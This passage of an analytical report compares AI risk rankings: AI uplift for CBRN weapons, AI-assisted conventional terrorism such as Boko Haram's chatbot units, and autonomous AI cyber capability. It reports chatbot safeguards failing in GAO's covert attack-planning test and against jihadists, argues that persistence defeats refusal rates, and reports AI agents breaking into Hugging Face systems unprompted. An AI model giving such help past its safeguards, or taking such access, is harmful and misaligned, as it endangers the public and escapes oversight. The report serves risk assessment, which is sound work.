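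These numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's range for the annual chance of an epidemic with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, reviewed the work. Their middle estimate was somewhat lower than his, at 0.6% with AI help and 0.1% without it. Their agreement is mildly reassuring about the method, but they were all guessing at how many people would try to cause an epidemic, which almost nobody has tried.

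### What limits each type of weapon

The letters in CBRN cover four weapons with different obstacles, and better information removes some obstacles much more easily than others.

| Weapon | Main limit now | Where AI could help | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Materials and facilities | Design, simulation and purchasing, mostly for states | Producing the material, at great expense |
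| Radiological | A radioactive source | General planning | Obtaining the source |
| Chemical | Production and delivery | Research and planning | Controlled ingredients, dangerous handling, practical skill |
| Biological | Laboratory skill | Teaching and solving problems | Working with living organisms, and delivery |

Much of this comparison comes from *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Bajema and Zarka interviewed and surveyed specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and held a workshop with experts. They divided making a weapon into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning the material into something usable) and delivery. A group has to succeed at every stage. AI is most useful in research, where much of the work is done on a computer.

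This explains why AI helps would-be nuclear terrorists least. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large facilities, a lot of money and experienced staff. Even perfect instructions would bring a terrorist group little closer to a bomb. Radiological weapons are technically simpler, but the attacker still needs radioactive material, which a chatbot can't provide. The damage from a radiological attack may also be largely economic. Carpenter and colleagues note that the US government requires insurers to estimate what such an attack would cost in damaged property, lost business and claims by workers.

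Chemical weapons fall in between. Bajema and Zarka report that AI could help with research and finding suppliers, but the maker still has to acquire large quantities of ingredients and handle them without being poisoned or caught. The amount produced also limits the harm, because a chemical does not multiply after release.

Biological weapons combine the features that worry Amodei most. Medicine and agriculture use much of the same equipment and knowledge, so the materials are easier to get than those for a nuclear weapon. Lack of skill is therefore a larger part of what holds attackers back, and AI might provide that skill. A contagious organism also reproduces, so the number of victims does not depend on how much the attacker made.

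OpenAI makes a similar distinction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, put all four CBRN types in one tracked category. The revised version still tracks biological and chemical capabilities, The Decoder reports. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of research topics because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

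Bajema and Zarka accept much of this comparison but reject the alarm. Most of their experts thought that AI would help sophisticated groups more than unskilled ones, and that its effect so far was "evolution" rather than revolution. Many observed that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably unable to act on the answers. Keeping organisms alive and effective is hard, and there is little data to train a model on how to do it. Amodei would reply that AI can also coach people patiently through the practical work. The experts gave their opinions over the year to September 2025, and Bajema and Zarka warned that the picture could change quickly, especially if AI becomes good at controlling laboratory robots.

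They also worry that attention to biology draws money and effort away from nuclear and chemical risks. That concern is fair for governments, which have to plan for threats from other governments as well as from terrorists.

### Proliferation to states

A government can hire scientists, order them to work on a weapon and pay for years of failure. The gap between skill and intent therefore matters little for states. AI would instead help them by speeding up research, making up for a shortage of specialists and hiding the work. The experts in Bajema and Zarka's study thought that technically advanced states had the most to gain from AI, since they can build their own models and train them on secret data. But AI developers and weapons builders rarely work in the same teams, and bureaucracies may be slow to bring them together.

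For a state that wants nuclear weapons, the main difficulty after obtaining the material is keeping the programme secret. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have promised not to acquire these weapons and allow the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect their civil nuclear sites. Inspectors and intelligence agencies concentrate on the production of nuclear material, which tends to require visible buildings or give off detectable traces. The final work on a weapon is much harder to find because it can take place in a small laboratory.

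Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies that help a state build or hide a weapon and technologies that help others detect it. Language models could guide less experienced staff through technical work, and modern manufacturing could make a programme smaller and less dependent on foreign suppliers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) described the use of AI in producing nuclear material as a neglected danger, because methods that improve a civil plant could also serve a covert one. AI can also help with detection by searching satellite images for unusual activity and trade records for suspicious purchases.

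Detection is ahead at present. Allison and Herzog fear that it will fall behind because companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons, while governments tend to upgrade their monitoring after a crisis, such as the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had a large secret programme. They expressed the race as

Relative advantage = P − D

where P is the ability to hide a programme and D the ability to detect one. They set P at 20 and D at 50 for 2025, on a scale of their own, and assumed one covert attempt somewhere in the world every 20 years on average. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᴿ. The table gives that chance for different rates of progress in the technologies that help with building and hiding.

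| Time for these technologies to double | Ordinary detection, attempts stay equally common | Ordinary detection, states try more often when detection is weak | Major early upgrades to detection, states try more often when it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection removes almost all of the risk if progress is slow, but far less of it if progress is very fast. In that case, Allison and Herzog think governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They offer the model as a way to organise the problem and do not treat its results as forecasts. The 76% figure depends heavily on the assumption that states would become up to four times as likely to seek a bomb. Without that assumption, the same rate of progress gives 33%.

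It is also reasonable to doubt that governments could easily use AI for this purpose. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who argues that states often struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is already in wide commercial use, so most countries will have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations. Their reply is good for general research and programming, but less convincing for enrichment, where experience with the equipment matters more.

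### New routes to nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, examined these possibilities in November 2025. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 senior specialists in nuclear security and technology, and reported the range of opinions without seeking a consensus. One of their three main findings about danger was an increased risk of nuclear proliferation and terrorism. The other two concerned attacks on existing nuclear forces and new ways a nuclear war might begin.

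Several interviewees were seriously concerned that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make it easier to enrich uranium in secret. Enrichment has already become cheaper and less energy-intensive, which also makes it easier to hide. A weapons programme needs far less enrichment than a civil power programme, so a secret plant can be relatively small. The interviewees feared that AI could make specialist knowledge more accessible, or speed up the discovery of new small-scale methods that are hard to detect. They also stressed how difficult it remains to create and maintain a nuclear weapons programme.

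The study is less useful for assessing terrorism. Shaw and colleagues said explicitly that they were not concentrating on whether AI gives uplift to groups with little capability. The danger they describe would reach terrorists mostly through the spread of enrichment, because a group could steal or buy weapons-usable material from more places. New enrichment methods could also make the material harder for investigators to trace after an explosion, and a government may be more willing to supply terrorists if it doesn't expect others to find out.

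AI could also help to close these routes. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, which researches illicit networks, used machine learning to search nuclear trade data. The method helped to find 50 new leads for analysts in a set of more than four million records.

### The two premises

The case for ranking mass-casualty terrorism first depends on AI giving unskilled people real uplift at every stage of making a weapon, including the practical work. Amodei says that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas. If AI doesn't help these people enough to produce a working weapon, the number of capable attackers will grow much less than he fears.

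The case also depends on some of the people whom AI makes capable of building such a weapon wanting it enough to persist. Amodei considers doubt about this the best objection to his argument. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent individuals. Most of them may also lack the patience for months of careful work.

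He calls this "very flimsy protection". Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were, and he argues that a desire to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Some people may also have a reason for wanting this that makes sense to them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the biologist Kevin Esvelt gave the example of someone who values the natural world above all else and sees humanity destroying it. Esvelt, who was a fairly radical environmentalist as a teenager, distinguished people who want to bring down civilisation from those who want to kill everyone. These examples show that such a motive is possible, but not how often it occurs in someone who would also persist until the work was finished.

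## The view that conventional terrorism is the likelier danger

Starting an epidemic would take months of laboratory work and a wish to kill on a huge scale. Shootings and car attacks take much less, and terrorists already commit many of them. Some analysts therefore think AI is more likely to cause deaths by improving conventional attacks than by helping anyone build a CBRN weapon.

Ryan Brobst made this case in *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense in September 2026. He is deputy director of a military research centre at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. He thinks the American government and AI companies focus so much on the most dangerous threats that they may overlook the most probable ones.

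### Turning failed plots into successful ones

Terrorists kill thousands of people every year with ordinary guns and explosives, while chemical and biological attacks have been rare. Brobst notes that bombs have often killed more people than the worst terrorist chemical attack, and that no terrorist has carried out a radiological or nuclear attack.

Many conventional plots also fail, and Brobst names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes. For example, a bomb does not go off, or a group cannot get its people and weapons to the same place. A chatbot could help with both, because it can answer technical questions and organise a plan. Brobst is especially worried about lone attackers and small cells, which have no larger organisation to train them.

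A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose terrorists attempt 100 attacks a year, and 40 succeed, killing an average of five people each, for a total of 200 deaths. If AI helps ten of the 60 failed attacks succeed, the total rises to 250. If it also raises the average number killed in a successful attack from five to six, the total reaches 300, a 50% increase with no new terrorists or weapons.

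Brobst does not estimate how many plots fail for these reasons. Police and intelligence services stop other plots, and AI may make some plotters easier to catch, because the company running it can keep a record of what they asked. Brobst wants AI companies to work with the authorities to identify plotters' accounts.

He also says AI can help in a less obvious way, by translating. In his example, militants in Africa ambush a Russian convoy and capture a heavy machine gun that none of them can operate. They find a Russian manual and an English video, and AI translates both into their language, Bambara. They can then use the gun in later attacks and perhaps capture more weapons. The information was already public, but Brobst argues that people are more likely to use information when it is easy to get.

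He complains that the companies hire CBRN specialists, discuss CBRN threats repeatedly in their risk reports and fund outside work on them, but do relatively little about conventional weapons. He wants them to weigh the probability of an attack as well as its size. He also warns that a major attack planned with AI could lead to hasty regulation that holds back American companies and benefits China. The risk of such regulation is a reason for companies to act, but it doesn't affect how many people AI is likely to kill.

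The thousands of deaths a year are strong evidence about the danger of terrorism but weaker evidence about the danger of AI, because terrorists killed on that scale before they had chatbots. A ranking of AI risks depends on how many deaths AI adds. When the existing toll is large, even a small increase in the deadliness of attacks matters. If terrorists kill 8,000 people a year, attacks that are 10% deadlier would kill another 800. Whether AI has an effect near that size depends on how much deadlier better information makes an attack.

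### Whether knowledge explains the death tolls

Brobst answers by comparing two pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed five people by his count, which includes deaths after the bombing, while the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168. The San Bernardino shooting of 2015 killed 14, while the Paris attacks that year killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist with.

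One way to test this is to allow for the number of attackers.

| Attack | Deaths | Main attackers | Deaths per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2013 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | 2 | 84 |
| San Bernardino, 2015 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Paris, 2015 | 130 | About 10 | 13 |

The Paris attacks killed about nine times as many people as the San Bernardino shooting, but they involved about five times as many attackers, so deaths per attacker differed by less than a factor of two. ISIS organised the Paris attacks, and several of the men had been with it in Syria. A chatbot might have helped the San Bernardino couple plan better, but it could not have given them eight more attackers who were willing to die.

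The Oklahoma City and Boston bombings fit Brobst's explanation better. Two men were mainly responsible for each, but more than 30 times as many people died in Oklahoma City. The bombers there learned from military training, manuals and a white supremacist novel, and they built a far larger and more complex device. The brothers in Boston followed instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine. Brobst concludes that better information led to a much deadlier result.

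Knowledge is still only part of the explanation. A bomb weighing thousands of pounds takes money, storage, a large vehicle and purchases that somebody may notice. The Oklahoma City bomb also brought down much of an office building on the people inside, whereas the Boston bombs exploded in an open street. The Oklahoma City bombers carried out their attack in 1995, with no chatbot and very little internet. The information was available to people determined enough to look for it, so determination may have been scarcer than knowledge. A chatbot could plausibly reduce the determination an attacker needs, but Brobst cannot establish this from four attacks that he chose himself.

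### How Boko Haram used AI

The most detailed evidence on how terrorists use AI comes from Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a field study of the jihadist group Boko Haram. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in the country's north-east, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They came from both main factions, including Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the ISIS network. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade and needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk, she said in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a France 24 article republished by MCAC, a security centre in Maryland.

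The former members described AI as part of the group's routine work. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both factions had set up special units for it. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that each unit had five to 20 people, who put questions to the models and passed the answers on for use in daily operations. ISIS had supplied ISWAP with encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and training for several years. Juelich thinks other branches of ISIS have probably received similar training, because ISIS shares technical skills across its network.

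The group used AI before, during and after its attacks, including for tactical planning, support with weapons, operational security (keeping its activities hidden) and reviews of completed missions, according to HSToday. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates the group's use of AI to 2023 and reports that fighters asked how to plan raids, improve explosives carried by drones and operate weapons they had just captured. The captured weapons closely match Brobst's hypothetical machine gun. One former ISWAP member recalled that the group had learned from analysis with AI to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle instead of large numbers of fighters.

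Former members' accounts also bear on Brobst's point about incompetence. They told Juelich that AI had helped them build bombs that caused fewer casualties in their own ranks, ASIS reports. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If they are right, AI improves the group's bombs and also keeps experienced bomb-makers alive, who can then train others.

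The fighters mostly did this with commercial chatbots that anyone can use. The Decoder names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. In a passage quoted by ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, Juelich wrote that the companies' safeguards did not always stop the fighters. Her findings contradict a common view that jihadists have taken up AI slowly and mainly for propaganda. According to MCAC, Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher who was not involved, said her findings supported his own research.

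### How far the interviews can be trusted

Juelich's evidence is what former fighters told her, and some may have misremembered, exaggerated how advanced their group was, or said what they thought a researcher wanted to hear. Interviewing most of the fighters about twice would have helped her notice inconsistencies, as would her long experience of the group, but neither is a substitute for records of the fighters' conversations with the chatbots.

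All 27 had also left the group, and people who leave may differ from those who stay. According to ADF Magazine, they were mid-level commanders and technical specialists, so they were well placed to know about the AI units. But they probably had more contact with AI than ordinary fighters did, so their accounts may make its use seem more widespread than it was.

Published accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. MCAC puts the latest in mid-2025, and the Washington Examiner says 2025 and 2026. The best guide is Juelich's own account, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), which dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. The date of the AI use matters more, and ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved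 with the group in 2024. They were therefore describing chatbots much weaker than those of late 2026, with safeguards that the companies have since changed. The group may now get better answers or more refusals.

The study's main limitation is that it does not measure how much AI improved the group's capability, as HSToday acknowledges. It also does not establish that attacks became deadlier. Smaller units may work better, but Boko Haram might have learned that from its own defeats or from ISIS, which was advising ISWAP at the same time, rather than from AI. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare casualties before and after each unit began using AI, ideally alongside units that had no AI.

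The study is therefore good evidence that an established terrorist organisation found AI useful enough to assign people to it. It is weaker evidence for Brobst's fear about lone attackers, because Boko Haram already had weapons, money, territory and experienced fighters who could act on the answers. This fits what most of the weapons specialists Bajema and Zarka interviewed expected, that AI would help capable groups more than unskilled ones.

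### The GAO's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threaten national security or the economy. GAO looked at what a single user could obtain and released its results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 November.

Investigators chose the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, they settled on two scenarios, a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and tested them that spring without telling the companies. They did not publish their prompts, the technical instructions or which chatbot produced which plan.

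All four chatbots produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved explosives, and the other two involved attacking the grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. All four plans named targets and methods, and three suggested when to attack. Every test triggered the companies' safeguards, but they failed each time.

The investigators then checked whether the plans would work, using research, site visits and interviews with experts. One expert was the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO's Kevin Walsh said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that the experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the attacks on the grid would have an effect. But the plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reported in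 *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the targets.

GAO judged the plans feasible despite these errors. An attacker who visited the site would probably notice a wall. But nobody built a bomb or bought a weapon, so the test covered only the planning. A real attacker would still have to obtain the materials, handle them safely and avoid the police. Both bombing plans included advice on avoiding police attention, ABC News reports, but following that advice would be much harder than writing it.

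GAO also acknowledged that the information was not new. The chatbots combined it into a plan within hours, "rather than weeks or months". The saving in time is believable, but the test cannot give a figure for uplift because nobody in it did the same job with a search engine and no AI.

In an uplift study of planning, researchers could set a task such as organising a complicated delivery, and experts could mark the results without knowing who had used a chatbot. The researchers would need participants with different levels of skill, since GAO cautions that the time needed would vary with the user's experience. GAO's investigators may have been better at research than a typical lone attacker.

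ABC News reports that GAO tested each chatbot only once. The four successes in four attempts are still informative, because if such attempts worked only half the time, all four would succeed about 6% of the time. But one attempt per chatbot is far too few to compare the chatbots, especially when they faced different scenarios.

### What the companies said

Mascaro reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system, and that it took the finding seriously but could not verify the results. FedScoop adds that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models and said it uses several layers of protection. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four companies said their products had improved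 since the test.

Google's point is reasonable, since companies replace models quickly. But a newer model may also give a better plan if its safeguards fail, so the age of the tested models does not show that the danger has fallen. GAO would have to repeat the test on newer models to find out.

One company gave Walsh a breakdown of more than 300 prompts the investigators had submitted. About a third received harmless answers, a third were refused, and the rest were redirected to something less harmful. Walsh said this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but the investigators had still obtained what they wanted. The company counted individual answers, while GAO asked whether a persistent user could end up with a usable plan.

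The same problem affects any refusal rate. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps online platforms deal with terrorist content, found a refusal rate of 57% in its own test. If each attempt independently had a 57% chance of refusal, a user who tried five times would have only about a 6% chance of being refused every time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses once is likely to refuse a similar request, and the company may suspend the account. Even so, a refusal rate a little above half would not stop someone prepared to keep trying.

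Senator Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, has promised hearings. She called a major attack planned with AI "a question of when — not if".

### Attacks in which someone consulted AI

Attackers are known or alleged to have used chatbots in several cases. Brobst cites the January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas, in which the driver of a Tesla Cybertruck had used ChatGPT for help with the device. The driver, a serving special forces soldier, was the only person who died. Someone with that background may have needed little technical help, so the case is weak evidence that AI can enable an amateur to carry out a bombing.

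The attacker in a deadly shooting at a Canadian school in February 2026 allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. Authorities say a gunman in Florida also used AI to plan a mass shooting, according to ABC News. Brobst calls the Las Vegas and Canadian attacks "canaries in the coal mine". These attacks may not all have been terrorism, but a chatbot that helps someone plan a shooting could help a terrorist in the same way.

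It is hard to tell from any of these cases whether AI changed the outcome. People carried out mass shootings long before chatbots existed, and a shooting requires less technical knowledge than a bombing. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will have consulted one, even if the answers make no difference. Investigators would need to find out what the attacker learned, whether he used it and whether he could easily have found it elsewhere.

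In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, according to ABC News. ISIS has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters. Brobst says its members have asked AI for help with homemade bombs and remote-controlled vehicles to carry them, though propaganda remains the group's most common use of AI. Terrorists' interest in AI is therefore real and widespread, but most of the public evidence concerns what they asked for rather than what they gained.

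### The reply from those who put mass-casualty weapons first

People who rank CBRN weapons first can accept almost all of this. Conventional attacks are more common, and AI will probably play a part in more of them. Their disagreement is about how many people would die. Amodei thinks a biological attack could kill millions, whereas the deadliest of Brobst's four examples killed 168 people. Under Righetti's assumptions, AI help would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year just from lone biological attackers. If conventional terrorism now kills 8,000 people a year, AI would have to make it two and a half times as deadly to add as many deaths.

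That comparison favours biological weapons only if Righetti's figures, which rest on guesses about intent, are roughly right. Brobst starts from real deaths but has no estimate of how many more AI would cause, so neither side's evidence settles the disagreement.

They can also argue that AI adds least where information is already easy to find. The brothers in Boston had a magazine, and GAO's investigators got nothing new from the chatbots. If conventional attackers mainly lack accomplices, money or nerve, better instructions will not change much. A would-be biological attacker has a harder technical problem, so good AI guidance might make more difference. Juelich's interviews count against part of this argument, since experienced fighters with access to manuals and ISIS advisers still thought AI was worth a dedicated staff. But those fighters were running a war and faced far more practical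 questions than a lone attacker planning a single shooting.

Some terrorism analysts also expect gradual change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Brobst would regard that as a serious danger, because many slightly deadlier attacks add up. Those who share Amodei's view would see it as another reason to concentrate on epidemics.

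The evidence from Nigeria may strengthen their case on its weakest point, whether attackers would persist. Small Wars Journal notes that Boko Haram has kept fighting for many years, has set up specialist AI teams and has been open to mass-casualty weapons. Nothing in the interviews suggests that the group was close to building a laboratory for such weapons. But an organisation that uses AI to improve its drones and bombs would already have trained people who could use it to work on more destructive weapons.

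## The view that cyberattack and infrastructure come first

Most public evidence on terrorists and AI is about what they asked chatbots. In cyberattacks, AI has done much of the work itself, and the companies that run the models have records of it. People who put cyber risk first think governments should prioritize the danger that is best documented and already causing losses.

British officials took this position in 2023, when they ranked digital risks first for both likelihood and impact. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, gave a more urgent warning on 1 December 2026, after two AI models broke into a well-protected test network. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency wants organisations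 to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Its job is computer security, so its warning is of little use for comparing cyber risk with the risk of an epidemic.

Cyberattacks can cause large losses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimates that a 2025 attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion. But hackers caused serious losses long before they had AI. As with conventional terrorism, a ranking of AI risks depends on how much harm AI adds.

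### The stages of an attack

An attacker first studies possible targets and looks for a weakness, such as a software flaw or an employee who can be tricked into giving up a password. The attacker then prepares the tools, gets in, and moves from the first computer to more valuable ones while trying to stay hidden. Finally, the attacker steals, locks or destroys something.

AI can help at every stage of a cyberattack. It can write convincing messages to employees, search software for flaws, write and disguise malicious code, and decide what to try next. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found activity in all 14 categories of a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malicious software, and 6.5% used it to move around inside networks they had already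 entered.

These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught misusing its models. Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated hackers may use open-weight models or other companies' models to avoid being watched.

### The evidence in early 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a useful baseline because it separates what AI could do from what anyone could prove it had done. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some they had not intended. But Bengio and colleagues caution that skill at reading source code does not reliably carry over to attacks in which the code is hidden. Another AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

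They also describe an intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a human operator chose the targets, and AI agents did 80–90% of the tactical work at a pace no human could match. People stepped in only for critical decisions.

For each main type of attack, Bengio and colleagues compared the trend in 2024 and 2025 with the evidence that AI was responsible.

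| Type of attack | Trend | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (deceptive messages) and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely contributed |
| Theft of data and passwords | Increase | Limited, and probably smaller than other causes |
| Development of new attack tools | Increase | Some, but probably smaller than other causes |

One source found that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose by 87% in a year. AI's contribution to such attacks appeared limited, although some of the attackers would probably not have tried without it. Better detection can also make attacks look more common. By February 2026, there was already strong evidence that attackers used AI, but much weaker evidence that AI had increased the total harm.

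Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out entirely on its own. Models still lost track of what they were doing, ran irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors. Hackers also had little reason to change their methods. One participant at a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts remarked that criminals make plenty of money without AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026).

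### What changed during 2026

Five months later Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported that an AI agent system had broken into some of its internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as driven "end to end" by AI. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's models, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The incident is good evidence of what AI can do to a real company's defences, but not of how criminals were using it.

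Evidence about hostile users came from Google. In May it reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). In November it reported that an AI framework had turned flaws into working attacks by itself in real operations. State hackers and criminal groups were also using teams of AI agents to speed up their intrusions (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's AI security products alongside these findings, which is a reason for some caution about its headline.

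The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has no such products to sell. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to take over by itself. The first range any model completed was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

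AISI then introduced a harder test, Zero Energy, which took five months to build and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Cyber range | Description | Results | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 |
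| Cooling Tower | Undefended network with industrial equipment | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary user would not get the same performance.

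Progress looks so sudden partly because modest gains in reliability at each step compound over a long attack. If a model completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time and cannot retry, it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72% of the time.

AISI has also measured the length of cyber task, in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The estimates for the longest tasks rest on only six examples, and the newest models did so well on them that the test could barely measure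 their limit.

OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI's results support that rating. OpenAI uses the term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found limits in that model's ability to solve problems in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

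These abilities do not stay with the leading companies for long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight Chinese model matched a closed model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges. The Chinese model's developer released its weights in November, about five months after the closed model came out.

### More software flaws, and slow repairs

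Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws, and what kinds of flaws they find.

Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded software flaws, but if that share stays constant, the number they exploit grows as more flaws are recorded. For example, if attackers exploit 1% of recorded flaws and the yearly total rises from 50,000 to 100,000, the number they exploit doubles from 500 to 1,000. Defenders also look for flaws, however, and software becomes safer when its owner finds and repairs a flaw before attackers find it.

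The difficult part is fixing software flaws. Large companies can often assign staff to do this quickly, but much other software depends on small teams or volunteers. If people using AI report flaws faster than these teams can work through them, known flaws will stay unfixed for longer.

A software patch protects nobody until users install it. An office can usually update a laptop overnight, but a water company may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

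### From a computer intrusion to physical harm

An intruder in an office network can read emails and lock files. To cause physical harm directly, the intruder has to reach industrial control systems and make them do something dangerous. These systems are the computers that open valves, run pumps and switch circuits.

Attackers can also disrupt a physical service without reaching the systems that control it. In 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company itself shut down the pipeline for several days because it did not know how far the intruders had got.

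Control systems are harder to damage for several reasons. Many owners separate them from the office network and the internet. Equipment varies from plant to plant, so a method that works at one may fail at the next, whereas millions of offices run the same software. The attacker also has to understand the physical process, since switching off a pump may do nothing if another one starts. Independent safety devices are another obstacle. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens at high pressure whatever the computer shows.

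Staff can also often operate equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours, partly by switching circuits manually at the substations.

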